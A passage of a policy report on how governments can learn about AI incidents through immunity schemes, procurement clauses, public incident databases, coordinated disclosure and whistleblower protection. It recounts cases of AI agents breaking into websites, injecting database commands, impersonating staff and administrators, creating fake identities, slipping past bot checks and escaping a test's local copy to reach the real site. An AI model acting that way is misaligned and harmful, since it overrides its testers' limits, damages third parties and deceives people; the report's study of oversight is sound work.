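Protecting companies from lawsuits also harms victims. Legislators can reduce that harm by keeping the report out of court while letting victims sue on other evidence, but in many AI cases the victim has none. The Philadelphia police, for example, could not have known that an AI system had sent their false tip until Anthropic told them. Legislators could address this by protecting only companies that notify the victim and preserve the logs, but companies would then find the protection less attractive.

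### What can a government offer if it has no penalties to waive?

A government with no AI reporting law may still have other penalties to waive, since most governments enforce laws on computer crime, privacy and consumer protection. If an AI agent breaks into a server, its developer may face penalties under several of these laws. Different bodies enforce them, so an AI agency can promise to waive only the penalties it controls, unless prosecutors and other regulators agree to waive theirs.

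NASA, which could not penalize anyone, offered a trusted place to send reports, and the FAA supplied the immunity. That immunity is of little use for the 42% of reports that involve no infraction. An institute that tests AI models but cannot punish anyone, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, may therefore be a better recipient than a regulator. Companies would still have to trust it not to pass their reports on.

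The limits on what an agency can promise vary between countries, but they tend to follow this pattern:

| Protection | What an agency can promise alone | What usually needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | It will not use its own powers against the reporter | Binding prosecutors and regulators that have not agreed |
| No use of the report | It will not rely on the report in its own cases | Keeping the report out of private lawsuits |
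| Confidentiality | Its staff will not volunteer names or details | Refusing public-records requests that no existing exemption covers |
| De-identification | It will remove identifying details before sharing a report | Destroying originals that record-keeping law requires it to retain |

The FAA's near-collision study combined two of these. The agency waived penalties under its own policy, but it relied on a section of the Federal Aviation Act to withhold reports from the public, and that section required the reporter to object to disclosure in writing. An AI agency that promised secrecy without checking its public-records law might have to break that promise the first time someone requested a report. It may also be unable to refuse a request from its own legislature. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach became public because an Australian senator asked for the government's correspondence.

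Keeping reports secret can protect the reporter, but it can also shield the agency from scrutiny. The consumer group could expose the FAA's undercounting only because it had a legal right to the raw reports. A statute could address this by exempting the reports from disclosure while requiring the agency to publish how many it received, how serious they were and what it did about them.

Lawsuits are the largest risk of reporting that an agency cannot remove by itself. In the earlier example, a company reported its incident once legal protection cut the cost of reporting from 10 units to 5. If most of that reduction came from protection against lawsuits, a government that could offer only confidentiality might not persuade the company to report.

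Promises made by policy are also easier to withdraw. The FAA gave immunity in 1968 and ended it after 1971, and Bond tried to end it again in 1979 without the usual public consultation. A company that reports an incident today may face consequences years later, when different officials are in charge.

IAPS suggests that a government that cannot fine developers could instead hold a deposit and withhold it if necessary. Developers would pay the deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. The government would need only the developers' agreement, but it would first have to give them a reason to join.

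## What can a government learn through its own purchasing?

A government that buys AI can make reporting a condition of the sale. The supplier accepts the duty by signing the contract, so no legislature has to pass a reporting law. The US Defense Department has used such a clause for cyber incidents for years. In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the US government, introduced a clause for large language models.

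### How a contract creates a duty

Suppose a tax office buys an AI assistant, and the contract requires the supplier to tell the office within three days if the assistant exposes taxpayers' records. If the supplier hides a leak and the office finds out, the office can end the contract for breach. It can also count the breach against the supplier the next time it buys software, and US agencies can temporarily bar a company from new federal contracts.

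A supplier that kept billing the US government while concealing the leak may also be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times what it lost to a fraudulent bill. *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting for Government Contractors*, a guide from the vendor Bureauify, lists contract termination and liability under this act as possible results of missing the deadline in the defence clause.

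The threat of losing a contract works like the fine in the earlier example, where a company that hid a break-in lost 8 units on average and would have lost 10 by reporting it. If exposure would also cost the company a contract that brings in 30 units of profit, silence costs it 0.2 × (40 + 30) = 14 units on average, so reporting is better for the company. Any contract worth more than 10 units to the company would be enough. As with the fine, the contract would have to be worth far more to make a company report a near-miss.

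### The defence clause on cyber incidents

The Pentagon's clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), covers contractors' unclassified computer systems that hold sensitive defence information, such as engineering drawings with a military use. It defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that compromise a system or its information, or that have an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on either. The word "potentially" means the definition also covers events that have not yet done harm, which most AI reporting laws leave out.

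A compromise can be unintentional and doesn't require an attacker. If a contractor's own AI agent uploads missile drawings to a public website while tidying files, the contractor probably has a cyber incident to report, even though the drafters likely had foreign spies in mind.

A contractor that discovers an incident must do the following:

1. It looks for evidence of compromise and identifies the computers, data and user accounts affected. It also checks other systems on its network that the incident may have reached.
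2. It reports to the department through a dedicated website within 72 hours of the discovery.
3. It sends any malicious software it has isolated to the department's Cyber Crime Center.
4. It keeps copies of the affected systems, along with the relevant network records, for at least 90 days after it files the report, so that the department can ask for them.
5. If the department asks, it provides access to any further information or equipment that investigators need for a forensic analysis.

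The fourth and fifth steps give the Pentagon something close to a power of inspection by agreement. They would be valuable for AI incidents because officials could check a company's account against its logs. However, the contractor has to preserve evidence only once it discovers the incident. A company that routinely deletes its logs after a month and takes two months to notice an incident could lose the evidence without breaking this part of the clause.

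The 72 hours also start at discovery, so the clause limits the notification lag but not the detection lag.

Contractors must put the same clause, changing only the names of the parties, into subcontracts that involve the protected information or critical support for military operations. A subcontractor reports directly to the department and gives the main contractor the number of its report, so the main contractor learns that a report exists but cannot soften it or hold it back. Cloud companies that store the protected information for a contractor must meet the same reporting and preservation requirements. An AI developer that hosts its model for a defence contractor could therefore have these duties without ever dealing with the Pentagon.

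The clause also requires the department to protect information that identifies the contractor. The department may still share reports with organisations that the incident could affect, people helping to diagnose it, and law enforcement. It does not promise to waive penalties, so a contractor whose poor security caused the incident gives its customer evidence against itself when it reports.

The clause goes into every defence contract except those solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, according to *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a page from ND-ISAC, an information-sharing group for defence companies. The exception might apply if the Pentagon bought the same chatbot subscription that any office can buy.

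### Whether contractors and officials complied

The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors had not consistently put the required security controls in place, and that the offices awarding the contracts had not checked whether they had. This affects reporting because a contractor with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents, and the reporting deadline starts to run only when the contractor discovers one.

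In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Defense Department handled information about incidents. The department's records were often incomplete, and it could not always show that the right leaders had heard about critical incidents on its own networks. It had also not decided whether to share information about incidents at defence companies with everyone in the department who might need it.

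The Pentagon planned to check contractors' security more thoroughly by requiring many of them to hire outside assessors in the second phase of a certification scheme. A July 2026 memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department is now called, refers to an order suspending the move to that phase. For now, the department will rely more on contractors' assessments of their own security.

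### The US rules for buying AI

The White House issued memoranda in 2024 that required government contractors to report "serious AI incidents" to federal agencies, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* recounts. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced them with two memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management. M-25-21 covers agencies' own use of AI, and M-25-22 covers their purchases of it.

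Both memos instruct agencies, not companies, so a supplier owes an agency a report only if the contract requires one. M-25-22 told agencies to include certain terms in AI contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). OMB added guidance in December 2025 that imposed documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors, but that guidance was meant to carry out an order against ideological bias in AI models.

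GSA published its first draft of a standard AI clause in March 2026 and a narrower one in June. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the June draft required a supplier to notify the government within 72 hours of discovering an incident that affected the handling of government data, and to send daily updates after that. "Government data" included what officials typed into the model and the model's responses. If a chatbot showed one agency's questions to another customer, the supplier would have had to report it.

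The final clause took effect on 19 October. It applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product that handles government data, and it overrides conflicting terms in the supplier's standard agreements. Suppliers must notify the government within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). They must also disclose, within seven calendar days, any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, increases its bias or makes it less truthful, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Will does not mention the June draft's separate notice for data incidents, but a short news report could easily leave out a term that had not changed.

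| Rule | What a supplier must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence cyber clause | Cyber incidents that affect protected information, the systems that hold it, or critical support | 72 hours from discovery | In use |
| OMB memo M-25-21 | Nothing directly, since it covers agencies' own use of AI | None for suppliers | Issued April 2025 |
| OMB memo M-25-22 | Whatever the agency writes into the contract | Set by the contract | Issued April 2025 |
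| GSA clause, June draft | Incidents affecting the handling of government data | 72 hours from discovery, then daily updates | Replaced by the final clause |
| GSA clause, final | Material violations of the clause | 72 hours | In force since 19 October 2026 |
| GSA clause, final | Changes that weaken guardrails or make the model worse in certain other ways | 7 calendar days | In force since 19 October 2026 |

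The notice of weakened guardrails is unusual because it can reach the government before anything has gone wrong. But the supplier decides whether a change is "material", and a developer that updates its models often will have to make that judgment many times a year.

The final clause also lets the government run automated tests of a model for safety, truthfulness and other qualities, and suspend its use at any time. Of these provisions, only testing can help officials find a fault the supplier has not noticed or does not want to mention.

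GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that applies without formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can choose to add it to existing contracts. GSA can withdraw the clause, and a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment is still to come.

### What the clauses have revealed about AI

None of the 2026 AI incidents described in earlier sections became known through a purchasing clause. GSA's clause took effect after the summer's incidents, so it could not have revealed them. Notices under the clause go to a contracting officer, not the public, so an agency could receive one without anyone else hearing of it.

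The limited scope of these clauses is a stronger reason to expect governments to learn little from them about failures like those of the summer. GSA's clause does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. Even if Australia had been an OpenAI customer with a clause like GSA's in its contract, the clause would not have covered the Medicare breach, because the agent was not part of any product Australia had bought.

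One of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, and an agency that used it would have had good reason to want to know about the attack. But the seven-day notice covers changes to a model, not discoveries about it. Sol did not change when OpenAI learned what its agents had done, so the company would probably not have owed its customers notice.

A government's contract could require the supplier to report any serious incident involving the model being bought or a closely related one, including incidents in the supplier's own tests. This requirement would cover much of what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily in the autumn. But the supplier would have to agree to it, and a company with many customers might worry about having to send each of them a confidential account of the same failure.

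### Britain's records of its own systems

A government also needs to know which AI systems it is using. If a developer warns that one of its models has a fault, someone in government has to find out which offices rely on that model. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard could help, because it has central government departments publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. Each record explains what the tool does, how people oversee it, who supplied it and what risks the department expects.

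Departments have been slow to publish. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the government announced that the standard would be mandatory for departments. The requirement is a government policy with no basis in statute, and departments can leave out tools for reasons such as national security. With so few records, an official could not conclude that a department with no records was not using AI.

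The records also describe how a tool should work, so a department that discovers its benefits tool has been rejecting valid claims can leave its published description unchanged. The government would learn more about failures if the standard required departments to add each known incident to the record.

### Bargaining power

The tax office in the earlier example can threaten a supplier only with the loss of its own contract. If that contract brings the supplier 2 units of profit, hiding a break-in costs the supplier 0.2 × (40 + 2) = 8.4 units on average, less than the 10 it would lose by reporting. If six such offices bought together and would all leave together, the supplier would risk losing 12 units of profit. Hiding the break-in would then cost it 10.4 units on average, so it would do slightly better to report. Small countries might likewise have more leverage with a joint contract than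 with separate ones.

Even a large customer's threat to end a contract is weaker when the customer depends on the supplier. Suppose a ministry's contract is worth 30 units, but the ministry has built its work around the model and would end the contract in only one in four cases of concealment. The supplier would lose an average of 7.5 units from the contract if its concealment is discovered, and its expected loss from staying silent is 0.2 × 47.5 = 9.5. That is too little to make it report, though the risk of losing the full 30 would have been more than enough. A right to suspend use, as in GSA's clause, is easier to exercise than a right to terminate because the ministry can restore the service afterwards, but the ministry still needs another way to do the work in the meantime.

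Suppliers can also bargain over the terms before they accept them. GSA's March draft of its AI contract clause would have stopped an AI system from refusing a government request because of its supplier's policies. Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the agency had dropped this provision by June. The June draft also excused suppliers from disclosing source code, model weights and trade secrets, and gave them a chance to fix certain breaches before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An investigator trying to find out why a model failed might well need some of the information that suppliers could withhold.

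Companies continued to object to the clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics of the June draft, and a contractors' association complained that the draft departed from common commercial practice (CGP, 2026). The June draft required suppliers to report any known failure to follow the clause within 72 hours, but the final version requires this only for material violations. GSA also limited what a supplier must pay towards removing its system if the government ends the contract for cause. The Cap is 25% of the value of the affected order.

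The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 reportedly began with an ultimatum that the company allow the military to use its model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic refused, and the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The dispute showed that the government could threaten a supplier with the loss of far more than one contract but, even as the world's largest buyer, could not make a frontier developer accept a term it strongly opposed.

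That dispute was about how the military could use the model, and a duty to report incidents would probably meet less resistance. But its outcome shows a weakness in relying on contracts for information, since a government that drops a supplier also loses any reports the contract promised. The supplier's agents can still use the government's public websites, as Anthropic's did when they filled out visa applications on the State Department's site.

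## What do outsiders and employees reveal?

Journalists, researchers and engineers can report a company's failures without its consent, so a government can learn from them even if it buys nothing from the company and has no reporting law to enforce. But the press mostly covers newsworthy harm, outside researchers see only the traces that AI agents leave in public, and victims often see the damage without its cause. Employees see the most but also take the greatest risk when they report a failure.

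### The public databases

Three public collections are meant to record AI incidents from around the world: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

An event gets into the AI Incident Database when someone submits a report of it. Most contributors happen to read an article about an incident and send it in, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to find cases in other languages. AIAAIC also takes submissions from the public. The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. It draws on Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that cover the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

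Suppose again that an AI agent copies files from a hospital's server. If a local newspaper covers it, the OECD's software may pick up the article, and the AI Incident Database will include the case if a contributor notices it. If nobody writes about it, the case will probably not reach the OECD, the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC. AIAAIC's definition of an incident, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, requires an event "that becomes public".

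*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database held 759 incidents in September 2024. By the spring of 2026, it held 1,460. At that time, the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By early December, the OECD put the combined total at about 19,660. This growth doesn't show that AI is becoming more dangerous, and the OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI.

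Adding the databases together would not give a world total, because they draw on much of the same press and many events would be counted twice. They also divide events differently. The OECD's software sometimes treats a running story as one incident, and the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title. Matching entries by hand is slow. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database share only basic fields, such as the title, the date and the names of the developer and deployer. Careful matching would still be worth the effort, because the overlap between two lists can help estimate how many events are missing from both.

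Press coverage skews this evidence in several ways. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database relies almost exclusively on English-language reports, and that the press favours surprising or controversial events. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that the database's entries mostly concern American companies' systems, and that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of them. If two or three of those submitters stopped contributing, the number of recorded incidents could fall sharply even if AI systems failed just as often. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted reports into 14 themes and found that the share of coverage rose for some and fell for others, which may reflect editors' choices more than changes in AI.

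Officials need to sort the entries in the incident database before using them. In September 2026, its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed a new entry about a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife. A local television station had reported the case in October 2022, so counting incidents by date of entry would place it about four years late. The cameras had worked as intended, so an official looking for faulty AI systems would want to set the case aside, while one worried about police misuse of AI would want to keep it.

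The developer is also unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023, according to TIME. Daniel Atherton of the AI Incident Database told the magazine that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate Meta but do not identify the tools the scammers used. A government reading such a report could learn that AI-made scams are spreading, but not which company's safeguards had failed.

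Despite these faults, outsiders can compare a database with companies' own statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that US-listed companies had disclosed to investors. It could not include OpenAI, which was not filing such disclosures but had more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The comparison was also lenient, because a company passed if its filing mentioned the right type of risk, even if it did not describe the incident.

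### How well press reports match compelled ones

Epidemiologists have long worked with counts that depend on who gets tested and how quickly laboratories report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, published in April 2026, applies their methods to the AI Incident Database. It makes up to three corrections to the monthly figures:

- It estimates how many recent events have happened but not yet reached the database.
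- It divides by a measure of use, such as miles driven, because twice as many incidents may only mean twice as many cars.
- It removes changes that follow public attention, which it measures by Google searches.

It then assigns each month to one of six phases, from no recorded incidents, through rapid growth, to a harm that is rare and under control.

Self-driving cars provide a rare check on the result because California requires companies that test them on its roads to report every collision. In the months that both sources covered, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rose and fell in step. The researchers also sorted each series into phases separately, and the two were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by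 chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7), or about 0.06 out of a possible 1.

This is a problem for a government that relies on the press, though the comparison is a little unfair. The state collects a form for every collision, however minor, and reporters have no reason to write about most of them. The database also seems to have included Tesla crashes under human supervision and incidents outside California, neither of which would appear in the state's figures.

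People who knew the industry learned more from reading the same articles than statistical analysis revealed. The researchers identified the arrival of Waymo's cars in 2016, a rival's entry in 2022 and that rival's withdrawal in 2023. Two of these dates matched the start and end of the period of greatest risk in the state's data. But the researchers had the benefit of hindsight, and an official reading the news in 2022 would have found it harder to tell which crash mattered.

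For deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people), the study had no mandatory reports to check its figures against. Its corrected figures show a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The study measured deepfake use by counting the people who had bookmarked popular deepfake software on a code-sharing site, which is a weak guide to how many used it.

The study also describes how a database built from press reports can become a source for the press. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database's blog said deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

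### Researchers who look for traces

Some outsiders search for incidents that nobody has reported. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, looks for signs of AI agents on the public internet in its series *Incident Investigations*. Several of its cases come from urlquery.net, a public service for inspecting web pages. In September 2026 the group reported that agents appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government websites. In October one of its volunteers traced attempts by MiniMax's models, the GLM series and xAI's Grok 4.5 to get past bot checks and to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency. The volunteer did not establish that any attempt to get past the checks had succeeded.

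This kind of work can therefore reach well beyond OpenAI and Anthropic, whose disclosures dominated the news. It is weaker at identifying who was responsible. In two of its five published cases, Transluce lists both the model and the operator as unknown. Even when Transluce can name the model, the operator may not be the developer, because anyone can run a model that its developer has released for download. A government could block the unwanted traffic but might not know whom to ask for the logs.

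An early public warning can help many unaware victims discover and report what happened, because website owners can search their own records once they know what to look for. After other sites reported visits from OpenAI's agents, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated and found that the agents had edited its wikis too, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI.

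### How researchers report a flaw

Researchers also find faults that have not yet hurt anyone, and must decide whom to tell. Software security has a settled practice for this, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a security flaw in a web browser reports it privately to the maker and sets a date for publication, often 90 days later. The maker confirms the flaw and releases an update that fixes it. The finder then publishes the details, and the flaw gets a number in a public catalogue so that users can check whether they have the fix. If the flaw affects many products, a coordinating body can warn all the makers at once. The publication date gives the finder some leverage, because the maker knows the details will come out even if it ignores the report.

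AI models fit this practice less well. People can usually reproduce a security flaw in a browser by repeating the same steps, but a model might give dangerous advice in one conversation out of 200, so the finder has to show how often it happens and under what conditions. The developer may also have no exact fix. Retraining might only cut the rate to one in 2,000, and the finder and the developer could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as fixed. Rival models often share a weakness, so a private report to one developer leaves the others exposed. If people have already downloaded a model, its developer cannot make them install a better version.

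*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed adapting the way security flaws in software are reported for use with AI. Researchers would report AI flaws on a standard form, and developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaw, not only security holes. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might concern. Such a centre could be useful to governments that cannot compel companies to report, because it would need only the cooperation of researchers to start receiving reports.

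### Safe harbours for research

A researcher who tests a model for dangerous behaviour often has to ask it for things that the company's terms of service forbid. The company can close the researcher's account, and perhaps sue under laws on computer crime or copyright. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argue that this discourages independent testing. They ask developers for a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure rules, and a technical commitment not to suspend accounts for such research. Companies could keep the second commitment by, for example, letting universities vet researchers in advance or offering a fair appeal.

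NASA's scheme for pilots protects people who report their own mistakes, which raises the worry that it shields negligence. A safe harbour for research doesn't raise that worry, because it protects people who find mistakes made by others. But a criminal could claim to be doing research. Requiring researchers to report promptly, avoid harm and leave other people's data alone removes most of this risk.

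After seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI widened its legal safe harbour to cover research into model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding software flaws, published standard terms that any company can adopt for good-faith AI research. But a company's promise binds only that company. If a test affects someone else's website, the owner can still sue and a prosecutor can still bring charges. A government can reduce that risk by telling researchers how its prosecutors will treat them. Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers, arguing that both bring out information that developers don't publish.

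### Testers and their own accidents

Organisations that test models can see the agents' logs, which most outsiders cannot, but their tests can also cause incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute reviewed 122 of its own test runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The institute stressed that these were not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent in late July.

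Unlike the databases and OpenAI's list of cases, the institute's figures include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. About 8% of the runs had a problem. That rate may not hold for other tests, let alone for ordinary use, but an official can at least compare it with the rate in next year's runs.

A private tester has customers and a reputation to protect, so its disclosures raise some of the same doubts as a developer's. The security firm Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers had invented a company as the target for a hacking test, and that the invented name matched a real web domain. The test environment had internet access, and in a handful of runs the models tried to break into the real domain. The domain's owner could have seen the attempts but would have had no way to guess that a badly chosen name had caused them.

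### Two accounts of one incident

In October 2026 a testing firm and the organisation its AI agents attacked each had a record of the same events. The firm, Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how they probed for hidden parts of the site, tried to inject commands into its database and posed as Epoch staff by name and job title. Trajectory then redirected them to a local copy of the site. They worked out that it was a copy, found the numerical address of the real site and went back to it twice.

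Both organisations published accounts on 13 November, though no regulator had required them to. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events and says the agents reached no private data. Epoch also proposed three standards: testers should get the informed consent of anyone whose systems a test may touch, monitor the test while it runs and report fully afterwards.

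Neely argues that each organisation was open because it could be certain that the other would publish. The earlier worked example supports this, since the company kept quiet only because exposure was unlikely. If the victim is sure to publish, the company loses the full 40 units by staying silent, compared with 10 by reporting. The tester also has a reason to be accurate, because readers can compare the two accounts.

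This does not explain why Trajectory also admitted a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, which Epoch could hardly have discovered from its own server logs. Trajectory sells careful testing, and may have judged that candour would win back more trust than it lost. Neely concedes that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open and that two reports are weak evidence for a general rule.

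The case also depended on the victim knowing whose agents had accessed its systems. Neither Hugging Face nor the Medicare agency knew this at first. If a government persuades developers to notify the owners of affected systems, those owners can protect themselves and also publish what happened. A developer that expects an owner to publish has less to gain from leaving details out of its own account.

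### What employees may safely say

Some failures are visible only from inside the company. If one of the OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' escapes in May had told a government, the report could have arrived six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

California has protected whistleblowing by certain employees of frontier developers since January 2026, under the same law that requires the developers to report critical safety incidents. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

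| | California | EU | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in general, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees and contractors, current or former |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Breaches of the AI Act and of many other EU laws | Breaches of federal law on AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, and substantial dangers to the public |
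| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority to act | The company, national authorities or EU bodies, and in some cases the public | Federal authorities, Congress, or managers in the company |

California's law also makes the largest developers run an anonymous internal channel and keep the person who used it informed. The law's limits matter more to governments elsewhere. Its AI provisions cover only reports to Californian and federal authorities, so they would not have covered an OpenAI engineer who wanted to tell Australia about the Medicare breach in August. They also apply only to employees whose job involves managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. An agent reading files on a statistics portal falls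 far short of that. An older Californian law protects employees more generally when they report suspected crimes, and might have helped.

The EU protects far more people, but only if they report a breach of law. An engineer who thinks a lawful test is reckless may have no protection. Most staff of the leading developers also work in the United States, where an EU rule against retaliation is of limited use to someone dismissed by an American employer. The federal bill would protect people who report dangers that break no law, and employers could not make staff waive that protection.

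Non-disparagement agreements have been an obstacle to disclosure. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the condition after journalists exposed it. Owning shares can also discourage disclosure without any agreement, since an employee who reveals a failure shortly before the company goes public may lower the value of their own shares.

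### What insiders have disclosed

Insiders have revealed things that companies kept to themselves. In July 2024 the New York Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and stolen details about its technology. OpenAI had told its staff and its board, but not the public or the FBI. A month before the report, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

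Unnamed sources also filled in parts of the record in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that an OpenAI agent attempting the same hacking test had also accessed material belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. In September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, and that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knew (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*). Some of these episodes may turn out to be harmless, so the figure is not directly comparable with the number of cases the companies have published, but officials could not have guessed from the published lists how many episodes the companies were reviewing.

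Leaks are hard to check. Modal declined to comment on the link to the hacking test, and readers of an anonymous claim cannot ask its source follow-up questions. A government with a trusted channel could ask whether the source had seen the logs or only heard about them from a colleague.

### Users and victims

Victims are best placed to notice an error about themselves. In one case from the AI Incident Database, an Australian patient agreed to let an AI system transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The system falsely wrote in her record that she took illegal drugs. The doctor could easily have missed the error, since the sentence wouldn't have looked odd to someone who didn't know her. The patient knew it was false, and because the clinic had asked for her consent, she also knew an AI system could have written it.

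Most victims lack that second piece of knowledge, as the Philadelphia police did when they received the false tip. Agents may also pose as people. Some of the OpenAI agents that took over the German wiki edited under a name that imitated an administrator's, with one letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one, according to an account quoted in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026). Moody adds that agents in the British institute's tests created fake human identities to deceive people. Anyone who was fooled and reported it would have reported a dishonest person, not an AI agent.

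Harm spread thinly across many people is even harder to recognise. Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in fifty. Each of those applicants sees a single rejection, which is common and proves nothing, and the company sees only a list of people it didn't hire. Sidhu and colleagues note that detecting such incidents depends entirely on reports from those affected, so somebody has to collect enough reports in one place for the pattern to show. Requiring companies to say when AI has made or shaped a decision would help, because applicants would at least know where to report their suspicions.

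### Reporting beyond the largest developers

Reporting laws for advanced AI mostly cover developers based on how much computing power or money they use for training. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this misses much of the danger. They find a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto more worrying than OpenAI's escapes. Researchers there showed that freely available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Developers would not see such a worm in their logs because the models would not be running on their servers.

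Matias and Zhang want reports from everyone involved in putting a model to use, including businesses that build agents on it. They would base the duty to report on how much autonomy a system has, what tools it can use and where it operates. They think New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, so they also want lower reporting costs and stronger rules on conflicts of interest.

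One objection is that the best-documented incidents of 2026 came from the largest developers, but this may be partly because those developers keep the fullest logs and attract the most journalists. Transluce's findings about MiniMax, GLM and Grok suggest as much. A stronger objection is that a reporting duty covering every small business that uses an agent would be expensive to enforce, and most of these businesses could not diagnose what had gone wrong. An open channel for voluntary reports from them would avoid much of that cost.

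### Noise and how to sort it

Reporting channels that anyone can use attract poor reports. People may blame AI for ordinary mistakes, repeat rumours or attack a company they dislike, and language models have made it easy to produce a convincing report of a fault that doesn't exist. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security holes because too many were worthless and AI-generated.

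Other fields deal with this by sorting reports, as NASA's analysts do in aviation, instead of closing the channel. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public tracker of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, grades each case by its evidence. Of 289 cases in November 2026, it rated 146 as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. It also shows readers when a case rests on a single independent publisher, as 201 of them do.

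Drug regulators accept reports from patients and doctors who only suspect that a medicine caused harm, and use arithmetic to find the reports worth pursuing. The same method could work for AI. Suppose a channel receives 200 complaints about one company's medical transcription system, and 20 of them (10%) are about drug use that the system invented. Of 1,800 complaints about competitors' systems, only 18 (1%) are about the same problem. An official could use this tenfold difference to decide where to look, even if many of the individual complaints are mistaken. It would not prove a fault, since a news story may have prompted people to complain about that company.

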